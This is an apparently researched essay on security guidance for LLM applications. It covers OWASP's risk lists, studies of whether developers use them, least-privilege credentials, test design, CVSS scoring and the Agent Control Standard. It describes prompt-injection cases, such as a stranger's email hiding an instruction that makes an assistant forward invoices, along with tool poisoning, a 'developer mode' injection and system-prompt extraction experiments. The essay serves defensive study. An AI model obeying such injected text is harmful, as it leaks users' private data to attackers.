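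A compromise is to map every framework to one hub, which takes nine tables instead of 45. OWASP's appendix does this with the LLM list as the hub. But two mappings can't always be combined. For example, OWASP's prompt injection is broader than both NIST's indirect prompt injection and jailbreaking in ATLAS. Someone who follows both rows without these relations will conclude that indirect injection and jailbreaking match, which no one has claimed. The hub works only if each row states its relation and readers draw only the conclusions that the combined relations support.

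The better argument for several vocabularies is that they serve different purposes. Damianakis and Psounis note that NIST, ATLAS and OWASP each divide the field along a different axis, and they had to place the categories of 44 earlier schemes on their own axis to compare them. An investigator needs the attacker's technique, a programmer needs the weakness in the code, and a manager needs to know what could happen to the company. A single list would either serve one of them well and the other two badly, or become too long to be useful. Some of the disagreement is also about substance. People disagree about whether a problem must involve an attacker to count as a security problem, and they would keep arguing about it elsewhere if a committee settled it by vote.

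So several vocabularies with good mappings seem the better choice, though good mappings take volunteers a lot of work. A small table that states how the terms relate, which versions it covers and who reviewed it would probably help developers more than a very large one without those details. For incidents, though, a shared identifier is worth insisting on. People who disagree about whether EchoLeak is injection, disclosure or poor output handling can all cite CVE-2025-32711 and know they mean the same flaw. CVE numbers are for flaws in products, so a case like Air Canada's chatbot needs a number from an incident database.

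## What studies show about whether developers use the guidance

Saying that developers "use" guidance can mean four things: that they have heard of it, that they understand it, that they have changed their products because of it, or that those changes stop attacks. The developer of the email assistant may have heard of the OWASP list without understanding it, understand it without changing her product, or change her product in a way that stops no attacks. People often cite a figure for one of these four things as evidence of another.

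| | For the developer of the email assistant | How a researcher could measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness | She knows that the list exists | Ask a random sample of developers which documents they know |
| Understanding | She can explain how a stranger's email could steer the assistant | Show developers a design and ask them to find the flaw |
| Action | She limits what the assistant can send and to whom | Inspect the code and the permissions |
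| Safety | Fewer attacks on the assistant succeed | Attack similar products built with and without the guidance |

Nobody seems to have published a study that follows developers of LLM applications from reading the OWASP list to releasing a safer product. The available evidence comes from research on other kinds of security advice, a few interviews and surveys from 2026, and tests of finished products.

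### What a download count measures

OWASP announced that people had downloaded the 2026 list more than 10,000 times within 48 hours. Many people were clearly interested, but they may not have been developers or have read the list. Journalists, vendors writing commentaries and the volunteers themselves also download it, and one person may do so twice. OWASP made the announcement four weeks after the list came out, when it presumably had a figure for the whole month, which would have shown whether the interest lasted.

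Praise for the list isn't much better evidence. Jason Rebholz, the chief executive of Evoke Security, recalled in the same announcement that OWASP's research was one of the few resources he could find when he began looking into agent security. He is describing real use, but his company sponsors the project. Kiribuchi and colleagues, who mention no such connection, call the list practical and clear, but they didn't test it on developers.

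Researchers know the list. *Benchmarking LLAMA Model Security Against OWASP Top 10 For LLM Applications* (2026), for example, bases its model tests on the list's categories. But researchers can use the categories to design an experiment without following the list's advice, so citations in papers are weak evidence of whether developers follow it.

### Good advice in the wrong quantity

The most thorough study of security advice is about advice for the public. In *A Comprehensive Quality Evaluation of Security and Privacy Advice on the Web*, Redmiles, Warford and colleagues (2020) started with what an ordinary person would find. They had 50 people write search queries, collected the top Google results and added pages that experts and librarians recommended. These documents contained 374 different pieces of advice, such as using a password manager.

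They then measured the quality of the advice in three ways. They tested how easy the documents were to understand. They asked members of the public how confident they were that they could follow each piece of advice, and how difficult, disruptive and time-consuming that would be. Finally, they asked security professionals whether following it would make a typical person safer. In total, 1,586 members of the public and 41 professionals took part.

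Most people found most of the individual pieces of advice at least somewhat practical and understandable, and the experts judged 89% of them useful. But the same experts between them named 118 measures for a "top five", and the public placed 146 among the top three things to attempt. The public's priorities had little or no correlation with those of the experts.

The experts may have disagreed partly because of the study's design. Three experts judged each piece of advice, so each expert judged about 27 of the 374 pieces on average and probably never compared them all. Still, a reader who consults several experts would face similar disagreement. Experts can also consider advice useful without it being effective. Some of them thought it harmful not to change passwords regularly, although NIST had already stopped recommending regular changes.

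In 2017, Acar, Stransky and colleagues examined security guidance for software developers in *Developers Need Support, Too*, because most developers search the web when they face a security problem. According to Assal and Chiasson's *Security in the Software Development Lifecycle* (2018), Acar's research found that most of these resources lacked concrete examples and some were out of date. Working examples led developers to write significantly more secure code.

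Examples can also do harm, because a programmer in a hurry can paste a faulty one straight into her product, whereas a vague paragraph on input checking may just have no effect. Neil and colleagues summarise Acar's papers from 2016 and 2017 as showing that security bugs were common in the guidance itself, so programmers were learning insecure habits from popular websites.

Both groups of researchers studied advice from before LLM applications were common. Their results suggest what could go wrong with the OWASP list, but they can't show whether those problems have occurred.

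### What people who build agents know

Research has long found low awareness of attacks on AI. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026) cites a study of 28 organisations in which most machine learning engineers and incident responders lacked the skills to secure their systems. The engineers' lack of skills is partly understandable, since *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022) concluded that incidents involving machine learning were less common than other security incidents.

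*Focused on the User, Overlooking the Risks* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed recent account of people who build agents. It draws on interviews with 28 independent developers in China, who are individuals or small teams that start their own projects and release them to the public. Thirteen had built their agents themselves or worked directly with a model's programming interface, and eight used platforms that require little or no code. Only one of the 28 had a background in security or privacy.

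Only one developer brought up prompt injection unasked, and compared it to attacks on databases, a comparison the NCSC now warns against. Eight recognised that attackers could make use of carefully worded text. One of them described a digital character that started meowing after a user typed "developer mode" in an on-screen comment and told it that it was a cat and should meow 100 times.

That developer had seen a direct prompt injection succeed, whether or not they knew the term. A survey whose only question is "Have you heard of prompt injection?" would miss some people who understand the attack and count others who know only the name.

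The developers worried most about harmful content and false answers. Zhang and colleagues think they were confusing the limitations of models with security risks. But OWASP's list of ten risks includes misinformation, so by OWASP's standard the developers had correctly identified one of them, though they had mostly missed the risk at the top of the list.

The developers had learned about risks from news, social media, friends, colleagues, chatbots and their own users. A few read research papers, and one had learned how to counter prompt injection in company training. Twenty-one of the 28 rarely read an outside service's formal documents, such as its privacy policy, before building on the service. Developers who learn this way will probably get OWASP's advice second-hand, if at all, from a post or a chatbot's answer that may be based on an old edition.

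Some of them had nevertheless done what the guidance recommends. Ten had restricted their agents to fixed workflows because they worried about unreliable behaviour. A fixed workflow also limits what a stranger's email can make an assistant do, so these developers had added a security measure without thinking of it as one. *Mental Models of Adversarial Machine Learning* (2021) describes something similar from 15 earlier interviews. In eight of them, practitioners mentioned a defence against attacks on machine learning, but often treated it as an ordinary part of the system unrelated to security.

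Zhang and colleagues relied on participants' descriptions of their own work, and people who volunteer for a study may be more engaged than others. A developer at a bank with a security team would probably know more than an independent developer. But free guidance should help independent developers most, since they have no security team to ask.

### From knowing to doing

Knowing about a security risk doesn't reliably lead developers to act on it. In *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), researchers watched developers use AI coding assistants to add a feature, start a project or fix existing code, whichever they chose. No participant put security requirements in the first prompt, not even those who had the necessary knowledge. *The AI tool can’t make it any worse* (Naiakshina, Speckels and colleagues, 2026) notes that in research from before AI assistants, developers also often needed explicit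 instructions before they implemented security measures.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports an even less encouraging result from a survey of 203 developers who use coding agents, conducted in August and September 2026. These agents regularly stop to ask permission for actions such as running a command or reading a file. Of the 147 respondents who knew of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved at least one kind of action without looking closely, compared with 43% of the 46 who reported knowing of none.

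People who use agents often may hear about more incidents and also approve more requests. But after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long respondents had used agents, and for how they had been recruited, the odds of careless approval were still about 2.8 times as high among those who knew of an incident (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 5.8). This doesn't show that awareness makes people careless, because candid respondents, for instance, may admit both to having heard of problems and to having ignored a warning. But the survey provides no evidence that hearing about more incidents makes people more careful.

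These respondents use agents, and most of them may never build one. They also learned about incidents rather than reading guidance on what to do. Still, the developer of the email assistant faces a similar gap between knowing and acting when she knows that a stranger's mail is dangerous but has a release due on Friday.

Companies that make AI tools also differ in how they act on the same knowledge. In *Are AI-assisted Development Tools Immune to Prompt Injection?*, Huang, Huang and Milani Fard (2026) compared seven widely used programs that connect models to outside tools through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP). They studied tool poisoning, in which an attacker hides instructions in the description that tells the model what a tool does. They rated the risk as low to medium for Claude Desktop, which scans incoming text and asks the user to confirm dangerous steps, and high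 for Cline. The makers of these products have surely heard of prompt injection, so differences in awareness are unlikely to explain why their safeguards differ. However, the ratings are qualitative judgements of products that change every few weeks.

### Whether the products are safer

Tests of finished products come closest to measuring safety. *Rethinking Assessments of Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) reports tests of 37 real-world applications with 185 malicious tasks and 21 ways of wording the attack. The tests used 143,745 queries, equal to the number of possible combinations. The real applications were more vulnerable than those researchers normally use in experiments.

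OWASP had ranked prompt injection first since 2023, but the experiment doesn't show whether its guidance failed, because there was no comparison group. The developers of those 37 applications may never have read the list, or they may have read it and made their products more secure than they would otherwise have been.

Vulnerability records have the same limitation. *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (2026) covers 295 GitHub security advisories from January 2025 to January 2026. The researchers matched 100 of them by hand to the 2025 edition of the OWASP list. The risks on the list were repeatedly found to involve ordinary programming mistakes. Excessive agency and prompt injection, for example, mostly involved familiar kinds of injection flaws. The advisories also had no standard way to indicate that an LLM was involved, which makes it hard to track whether such flaws become rarer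 after a new edition comes out.

In a controlled experiment, *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* (2026) found about a third fewer reported security problems in AI-generated web applications when the prompt contained instructions based on OWASP's guidance. The experiment tested AI models rather than developers.

Researchers could run a similar experiment with people by asking teams to build a small email assistant, giving a random half of them the OWASP list, and then sending every assistant the same hidden instructions. Suppose half of the assistants built without the list forwarded the invoices, compared with a quarter of those built with it. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that large at the usual 5% significance level, the researchers would need between 55 and 60 teams in each group. Recruiting that many teams is expensive, which may be why nobody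 has done it, but companies that spend up to $35,000 a year sponsoring the project could afford to help.

### What makes advice usable

Redmiles and colleagues found that their measures of the quality of advice correlated with whether people adopted it. OWASP could use the same questions on its own mitigations, asking developers how confident they are that they could implement each one and how long it would take. Advice that most developers find too disruptive would need an easier alternative or a better explanation.

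Existing studies suggest that readers need to know what to do first, since even experts given hundreds of sensible recommendations can't agree on a short list. OWASP's list has the advantage of being ranked, but it ranks risks rather than the tasks a developer has to choose between. The 2025 entry on unbounded consumption alone has 15 mitigations. It would be easier to follow if it told developers to set a spending limit first, though no one has tested whether developers who read a ranked list start at the top.

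It also helps developers to know who is responsible for a measure. Ten of the developers Zhang and colleagues interviewed passed responsibility for some risks to platforms, service providers or users. One said of data on a provider's platform, "that's their problems and responsibilities". But according to *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), which documents the safety features of agents in use, platforms for building agents generally offer safeguards as optional modules and leave customers to turn them on. If developers assume the platform is handling security, those safeguards may never be turned on.

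*Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026), based on authorised attacks, describes developers leaving security to the model through a vaguely worded prompt, or to end users who can't judge the risk. It recommends ready-made tools, such as a secure environment that a developer can add with a simple call, so that developers don't have to become experts in prompt injection. Such tools would probably help independent developers more than another guidance document. Someone still has to decide what the assistant may do inside that environment, because the tool's maker doesn't know which of the customer's emails are confidential.

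For the email assistant, "restrict permissions" is therefore incomplete advice. The mail provider has to offer narrow permissions, the developer has to request them, and the customer may have to approve an exception. The studies show that confusion about responsibility is common, but none tested whether naming a role in the guidance clears it up.

The evidence for code examples is stronger, because Acar's research linked them to the security of the code developers wrote. The GitHub advisories suggest that examples would suit LLM applications too. If prompt injection causes damage because a program runs a model's output as a command, a programmer can learn a lot from seeing the unsafe line next to a safe one. The independent developers also asked for this kind of help. One wanted step-by-step guides with built-in privacy reminders, and another wanted protections that a program could use with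 a single call. Volunteers would have to maintain the examples, since a faulty or outdated one could spread to many products.

Developers also need a way to check their work. Six of the 28 independent developers left out controls on their own servers because they assumed that reputable services were secure by default. Most of the agents in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* came with no information on safety evaluations, so the developers could hardly have confirmed this assumption from published tests. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, people who looked at the exact changes an agent had made to the code were less likely to approve four sensitive kinds of action without checking them, including destructive commands. This may simply be because cautious people do both, but a list of changes also gives a reviewer something more specific to examine than a request to "be careful".

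### Approval gates and fixed permissions

The security specialists ReversingLabs interviewed mostly agreed with the 2026 list's advice to limit the damage a fooled model can do, but disagreed about how developers would respond. Larry Maccherone of Lumenize accepts the advice in principle but worries that the industry will misread it. He expects security teams to respond to "contain the damage" by adding another gate, approval step or program that the agent must ask for permission.

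Maccherone doesn't think this can work, because an agent's behaviour is never quite the same twice. Reviewers can inspect ordinary software and sign it off before release, but they can't approve an agent's behaviour before it happens. He would rather have teams detect failures quickly, find the exact cause and let the system adapt so the same failure doesn't recur. He compares this to site reliability engineering, the work of keeping large online services running.

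The survey of coding agents supports his doubts about approval. In it, 64% of respondents often approved at least one kind of action without close review. The share was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote and 67% among everyone else, a difference small enough to be chance. People who gave their agents more freedom also tended to check requests less, so approval steps may provide the least protection when agents do the most.

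His prediction that teams will only add gates is harder to confirm. In the survey, 63% required approval or warnings before risky actions, but 53% also restricted what their agents could access. Respondents were not asked whether they had read the 2026 list. According to Huang and colleagues' summary, OWASP's 2025 edition recommended both human approval for high-risk actions and the narrowest possible permissions, so a team that only adds a gate is following the easier half of that advice.

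Dave Hayes of FusionAuth argues that permissions determine what a fooled model can do, and that ordinary code can enforce them the same way every time, even though the model is unpredictable. He would put less effort into making the model's input safe and more into its credentials, the digital keys that give it access to other systems. These should open only what the model needs, expire quickly and be easy to cancel. If a fooled agent can reach one record and not the whole database, he says, what would have been a breach becomes a minor event in the logs.

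A developer can limit which records an agent can reach without predicting what it will try to do with them, so Maccherone's argument about unpredictable behaviour doesn't defeat this proposal. For example, while the email assistant answers a stranger, its credential could give it access only to the messages exchanged with that stranger. A hidden instruction to forward the last ten invoices would then fail however the stranger worded it, and nobody would have to click "approve".

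Deciding what the assistant strictly needs is harder. If the stranger is a customer's client asking about a late delivery, the assistant may need the order record to give a useful answer, but the narrow credential doesn't give access to it. The developer then has to widen the permission or accept a less helpful product. Code can reliably enforce her decision even if it is a bad one.

An experiment on a simpler problem shows why Hayes wants the limits outside the model. Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, hid secrets in system prompts and tried to extract them with an automated attacker that improved its methods over hundreds of rounds. They tested nine sets of defences with more than 20,000 attacks. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. Only a filter in separate application code, which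 checked each answer against fixed rules, let no secret through, in 15,000 attacks.

The attacker learned from earlier attempts, so the attacks were not independent. If they had been, zero leaks in 15,000 would mean a true rate below about 1 in 5,000, with 95% confidence. A different attacker might also do better. Most of the team works for Swept AI, a vendor that recommends its own product for verifying such defences. More importantly, a program can easily detect a secret it has been given, but it is much harder to write a fixed rule that stops an invoice from going to a stranger while letting it go to the client who owes the money.

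Pete Pickerill of Liquibase, another of the specialists ReversingLabs interviewed, also wants someone or something other than the model to verify its work when an agent can change live systems. This fits with Maccherone's call for better feedback, because a team can only learn from failures that it notices. Only 20% of the developers in the survey by Wu and colleagues reported logging or auditing their agents' actions. Feedback also comes too late for some kinds of harm. A team that discovers the forwarded invoices within a minute can prevent further theft, but it can't recover the first ten.

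Wu and colleagues asked what would persuade developers to give agents more freedom. More than half of the answers were firm limits on the agents, visible actions or a way to undo mistakes. Hayes's permissions would provide the limits, and Maccherone's feedback depends on visible actions. Neither provides a way to undo mistakes, but the email assistant could hold each outgoing message for ten minutes so that the customer can cancel it.

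## Turning a list of risks into requirements, tests and machine-readable rules

A developer can't set firm limits on the email assistant from the phrase "excessive agency" alone. Somebody has to turn the phrase into decisions about particular tools, then into statements a tester can check and rules software can enforce. Each step makes the advice more exact, but it then applies to fewer products and usually goes out of date sooner. The first row below summarises OWASP's entry, and the other four are illustrations.

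| Form | Text for the email assistant |
|---|---|
| List entry | The assistant can do damage because it has too much functionality, permission or autonomy |
| Design rule | Give the assistant a function that replies within one conversation, and let it read only that conversation |
| Verification requirement | While the assistant handles one conversation, the mail service refuses its requests to read any other |
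| Automated test | Request an invoice from another conversation and check that the mail service refuses |
| Runtime policy | Before each tool call, deny any request for a message outside the current conversation |

### From the entry to a design

OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* covers attacks as well as accidents such as the deleted contract. Wording this general should last even if vendors change their terms. OWASP already notes that some vendors call its "extensions" tools, skills or plugins. But the entry sets no limit on agency, so two developers could read it and disagree about whether the assistant has too much.

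The design advice in the same entry is more concrete. Developers should remove extensions that the product doesn't need, cut unneeded functions from the rest and avoid open-ended ones, such as a function that runs any command. Each extension should use the customer's own limited permissions rather than a powerful shared account. The system that carries out a request should check whether it is allowed, whatever the model's output.

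One of OWASP's examples closely resembles the email assistant. A personal assistant only has to summarise incoming mail, but its developer has chosen a plugin that can also send it. A malicious email makes the assistant search the inbox for sensitive information and forward it. OWASP suggests using a plugin that only reads mail, using a read-only login, or making the user press "send" on every draft. The first two remove nothing that OWASP's assistant needs, since it has no reason to send mail. Customers of the email assistant pay for replies, so only the third can be applied to it unchanged, and it depends on people reading what they approve.

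The developer could instead narrow the sending function. A general function lets the model set the address, the text and the attachments. A narrower one accepts only the text, while ordinary code fills in the recipient from the conversation and allows no attachments. The hidden instruction can then no longer make the assistant send mail to an address outside the conversation. But the stranger is already in the conversation, so the assistant could still copy the contents of ten invoices into its reply, and the code would deliver them to the stranger. The developer therefore also needs one of Dave Hayes's narrow credentials, so that the assistant can read only this conversation.

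A programmer can build from a rule like this but not from the entry. However, the rule wouldn't stop the assistant from deleting the signed contract, and it applies only to products that handle mail. OWASP also publishes practical guides to agents and to Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers. Guidance tied to one protocol can be very specific, but much of it will need rewriting if developers move to another.

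### Requirements that two testers would mark the same way

A tester can't mark "The assistant has only the permissions it needs" as met without first deciding what the assistant needs. The version in the table specifies a request and the expected response. OWASP's AI Security Verification Standard (AISVS) is meant for statements like the one in the table and follows the pattern of the older ASVS for web software.

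Even the better version depends on what counts as a conversation. If the mail service groups messages by subject line, a stranger who copies the subject of an invoice email would join that conversation, and the assistant could read the invoices without breaking the requirement. The developer has to define "conversation" by something a stranger can't choose, such as a list of participants the customer has accepted.

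One requirement covers only part of one cause, so the other causes need their own requirements. For functionality, the requirement might be that the assistant has no function for permanently deleting mail. For autonomy, it might be that the service sends nothing to a new address until the customer has confirmed it. Two testers should agree on whether the assistant meets each requirement.

Suppose the company later adds a calendar function. The assistant could put the invoice details in a meeting invitation to the stranger and still meet every requirement, because the requirements all concern mail. Somebody has to go back to the broad entry and ask what the new function allows. The entry remains useful after the company has written its requirements, because they cover only what the company thought of when writing them.

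### Tests with and without the model

An automated test can check the mail service directly. The test program uses the assistant's credentials, identifies the conversation it is handling and requests a message from another one, which the service should reject. Because no model is involved, the result should be the same every time, and the company can run the test whenever someone changes the code.

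Testing the whole assistant is harder. The tester fills a mailbox with ten fake invoices, sends in an email with a hidden instruction and waits for the reply. If the attack works one time in twenty and the attempts are independent, there is about a 36% chance that 20 attempts will all fail. The tester needs 59 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success. A different wording might work more often, and results from one version of the model may not hold for the next.

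The tester also has to decide what counts as a failure. She could put a unique string in each fake invoice and search the assistant's replies for it, but the model might summarise the invoices and leave the string out. Checking the mail service's log for any request to read the invoices is safer.

The direct test gives a clear result but covers little. Because it refers to particular functions, it may break when a programmer renames one, even if the product is just as safe. The test of the whole assistant can uncover routes nobody thought of, but a pass is weaker evidence. A company needs both tests, but if it has time for only one, the direct test is probably the better choice.

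### Scoring a failure

A failed test doesn't show how urgent the repair is. Security teams usually rate flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which gives a score from 0 to 10. In version 3.1, the base score comes from eight questions, and most of the possible answers have a fixed numerical value.

For the stolen invoices, the attacker works over the network (0.85), faces no special difficulty (0.77), needs no account (0.85) and doesn't need the customer to do anything (0.85). The loss of confidentiality is high (0.56). To keep the example simple, we assume the attack damages nothing else and affects no other system.

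Exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 3.89

Impact = 6.42 × 0.56 ≈ 3.60

The sum, rounded up to one decimal place, is 7.5, which CVSS classes as high. But a second tester might decide that an attack that works only one time in twenty does face special difficulty. That answer has a value of 0.44 instead of 0.77, which lowers the score to 5.9, or medium. Both testers scored the same attack on the same product, so the decimal place suggests more precision than the method has.

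CVSS also does not measure how independently a program acts or which tools it can call. OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System builds on CVSS and adds factors for agents, such as autonomy and tool use. This should help distinguish an assistant that drafts replies from one that sends them. But someone still has to rate the autonomy, and people who disagree about what counts as difficult will probably disagree about that too.

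A score also belongs to one configuration. If the developer limits the assistant to the current conversation, the 7.5 no longer describes her product.

### The Agent Control Standard

The developer can enforce her rule inside the mail service, which is probably the best place if she has only one assistant. A company with a dozen agents from different vendors would rather write its rules once. The Agent Control Standard (ACS) is intended to let it do that.

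OWASP announced on 2 September 2026 that the GenAI project had received the Agent Control Standard (ACS) as a donation. It did not name the donor, but this was almost certainly the group around Zenity. Zenity published the standard's launch statement in May, which names two Zenity people, Michael Bargury and Rock Lambros, as coordinators. Lambros also co-led the 2026 LLM list. Forkast says that Zenity originally developed the standard. According to the launch statement, no single company owns or controls ACS, and its MIT licence does let anyone use and change it.

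OWASP's *Agent Control Standard (ACS)* describes its purpose as making rules portable between agent frameworks and enforcing them while the agent runs. Its basic mechanism is a hook, which Fogel (2026), in *Standardizing the Control Plane for AI Agents*, describes as code that the agent's host program runs before an action. The hook passes details such as the tool and its arguments to a separate program, the Guardian Agent, which decides what should happen. Fogel writes for Pillar Security, a founding contributor to ACS.

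A draft of version 0.1.0 from the Agent Control Standard project defines 16 hooks, at points such as the start of a session, a request for a tool and the storing of a memory. The Guardian has five possible answers: allow, deny, modify, ask and defer. For the email assistant, a policy might look like this in plain words:

```
Before each tool call:
  if it reads a message outside the current conversation, deny
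  if it sends mail to a new address, ask the customer
  if it permanently deletes a message, deny
  if it is any other known mail function, allow
  otherwise, deny
```

Because the last line is "deny", the calendar function will fail when the company adds it, until somebody writes a rule for it. That is annoying but hard to miss. If the line were "allow", the function would run with no warning that the policy didn't cover it.

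"Modify" is useful when a request is reasonable but too broad. In an example from OWASP's *Agent Observability Standard*, an agent requests an entire customer table, and the Guardian changes the query to return only the identifiers and names of up to 100 customers. The standard is probably an earlier version of ACS under another name, since it has the same three-part design and shares whole sentences with an early ACS text.

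One of the other two parts of ACS sends the agent's actions and the Guardian's decisions to the monitoring tools a security team already uses. The other keeps a list of the agent's models, tools and data sources. An optional extension reports changes to that list during a session, so a Guardian could refuse to continue if a calendar function appeared.

Much of what the email assistant needs is optional in ACS. Every conforming product must have a hook for tool requests, but the hook for retrieving knowledge is only recommended. If the assistant finds old emails through a retrieval step instead of a tool call, the Guardian might have no chance to stop it from fetching the invoices, even in a conforming product. Recording where each piece of text came from is also optional. Without that record, it is difficult to enforce a rule against sending mail after the assistant has read a stranger's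 message.

Version 0.1 of the Agent Control Standard (ACS) is a public preview, according to a copy of its README on GitHub. The roadmap includes a sample Guardian in version 1 and an agent that supports "deny" and "modify" in version 3. Vendors may move faster, and Fogel says Pillar is adopting ACS across its platform.

Another gap in the draft concerns "defer", which every conforming product must support. According to an issue on the Agent Control Standard tracker, the specification doesn't define what the agent should do next. One product might wait until a time limit expires and then apply a default decision, while another might send the Guardian more information and expect a new answer. Both readings are reasonable, and the person who opened the issue warns that products using different ones will not work together on deferred decisions.

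Microsoft has a competing open specification for controlling agents at runtime, the Agent Control Specification, which is also abbreviated ACS. A customer who reads that a product "supports ACS" would need to ask which specification it supports.

Neither a standard nor a Guardian guarantees a good policy. A company could install all the hooks and write a policy that allows everything. If it builds the Guardian from an LLM, the stranger's text might fool the Guardian as well as the assistant. Ordinary code can apply the rules above because it only has to check the conversation, the function and the address.

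### Instructions for coding assistants

Developers increasingly use AI assistants to write code, so some groups now write security guidance for the assistants to read. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) has a guide to writing these instructions, and CoSAI's Project CodeGuard supplies ready-made rules. A developer adds the rules to her project, and the assistant receives them with each request. She doesn't have to remember the advice, though she relies on the model to apply it.

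Sajadi, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Consider Security?*, tested what models do without such help. They gave 300 programming questions from the website Stack Overflow, all containing insecure code, to GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3. People on the site had pointed out the flaw in half of the questions. The researchers altered the other half, where nobody had, so that the models could not simply repeat something from their training data. The models warned about the flaws in 12.6% to 40% of cases, depending on the model and the set of questions.

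In one question, a developer asked why stray characters appeared at the end of web addresses. Her code also turned off the check that a website is genuine. All three models fixed the stray characters, but none mentioned that the check was off.

The researchers then took 50 questions on which all three models had missed the flaw, 25 from each set, and tried them again with GPT-4:

| Addition to the question | Warnings where people had noted the flaw | Warnings where nobody had |
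|---|---|---|
| "Address security vulnerabilities" | 19 of 25 | 6 of 25 |
| The same request with findings from CodeQL, a program that scans code for flaws | 24 of 25 | 20 of 25 |

A general reminder worked well for flaws that people had already discussed online, but much less well for the others. Naming the specific flaw helped a lot, but it also led GPT-4 to address the security problem without answering the developer's question in 4 of the 50 answers.

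The improvement is probably somewhat smaller than the table suggests. Sajadi and colleagues chose questions that the models had already failed, and a model's answers vary, so GPT-4 might have caught a few of the flaws on a second try without any addition. They also used CodeQL to identify flaws when they assembled the questions, which gave it an advantage it wouldn't have on a new project. They counted warnings and fixes in the answers, so the results don't show whether developers ended up with safer programs.

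In *Security of LLM-generated Code*, Morkonda, Selim and Assal (2026) gave 81 Python programming tasks to seven tools, including GPT-4o, Claude 3, Gemini and Amazon CodeWhisperer. Most of the tasks didn't mention security. They counted 995 vulnerabilities in the resulting 567 pieces of code. CodeWhisperer did best, with at least one vulnerability in 73% of its answers, compared with 85% to 90% for the other six tools.

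These figures may be worse than those for everyday code, because the tasks came from a collection designed to provoke 12 common kinds of flaw. GPT-4o identified 436 of the 995 vulnerabilities, some of them in its own code, and could have been wrong about many. Morkonda and colleagues rated about 98% of the vulnerabilities as high or critical, but they set severity by kind of flaw, and 11 of the 12 kinds had one of those two ratings. They did not compare the results with those of human programmers. One earlier experiment they cite found that developers with AI assistants were more likely to write insecure code, and another found no significant difference.

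The detailed results are more useful for anyone who writes instructions. The largest group, 381 vulnerabilities, exposed information, and 69% of those came from leaving a web application in debug mode, which lets visitors inspect it and even run code. That mistake accounts for about a quarter of all the vulnerabilities. CodeWhisperer's code never had this flaw, so a tool can avoid it. "Leave debug mode off" is a short rule that a program can check, and it would probably help more than a page on the importance of security.

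Morkonda and colleagues tried a more specific instruction in only one case. They first asked IBM's watsonx for a function that checks whether a website responds, and got seven lines that let an attacker run commands on the server. When they told watsonx to "validate and sanitize the input", it produced 36 lines with suitable checks. One example proves little, but it is consistent with the results from Stack Overflow and with the earlier experiment in which instructions based on OWASP's guidance reduced reported problems by about a third.

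A developer can write a specific instruction to prevent a flaw only if she already knows about the flaw. Morkonda and colleagues found that many pieces of code only partly protected stored passwords unless the task spelled out the missing step. Ready-made rules such as CodeGuard's could supply that knowledge, but neither experiment tested CodeGuard or the OpenSSF guide. Both experiments also used models that are now several generations old, and newer ones may need fewer reminders.

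An instruction to a coding assistant is still text that a model may ignore. In six of the 50 questions in the CodeQL experiment, GPT-4 ignored findings that named the flaw. The developer of the email assistant could tell her coding assistant never to write a general function for sending mail, but she should also have a test that fails if the code contains one.

### Using the list as a compliance checklist

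This takes much more work than listing the ten entries in a spreadsheet and marking each one "done". Companies have an incentive to settle for the spreadsheet, because customers may ask in a questionnaire whether a product "complies with the OWASP Top 10".

A team tracking the OWASP list in a spreadsheet might mark excessive agency "done" because it has limited how many messages the assistant can send in an hour. OWASP's entry includes rate limits, but only among measures that reduce the damage without preventing the problem. A limit of 20 messages an hour would not stop the assistant from sending ten invoices in one message. Even with all ten rows marked "done", the system may have ordinary flaws that the list leaves out, such as a weak access check on the server. A buyer who takes the spreadsheet as proof of security may be worse informed than one who knows that nobody has checked.

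The usual defense of a partial checklist is that it is better than none, which is often true for a small company without a security specialist. Going through the ten entries might take an afternoon, and checking which tools the assistant can call could reveal a delete function that nobody intended to include. Few such companies would have used that afternoon to work through a full verification standard.

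The reply is much less convincing once the checklist is used as evidence for someone else, because the team then has a reason to choose the easiest measure that justifies writing "done" and do nothing more. It is unclear how often this happens, since nobody seems to have compared companies that use the list this way with companies that use no list.

A small company can keep most of the benefit by changing what it writes in the spreadsheet. It could put the requirement it tested, the date, the product version and the result beside "excessive agency". If it has tested only whether the assistant can read other conversations, it should write that in the row and add a separate row for the calendar function, marked "not tested".
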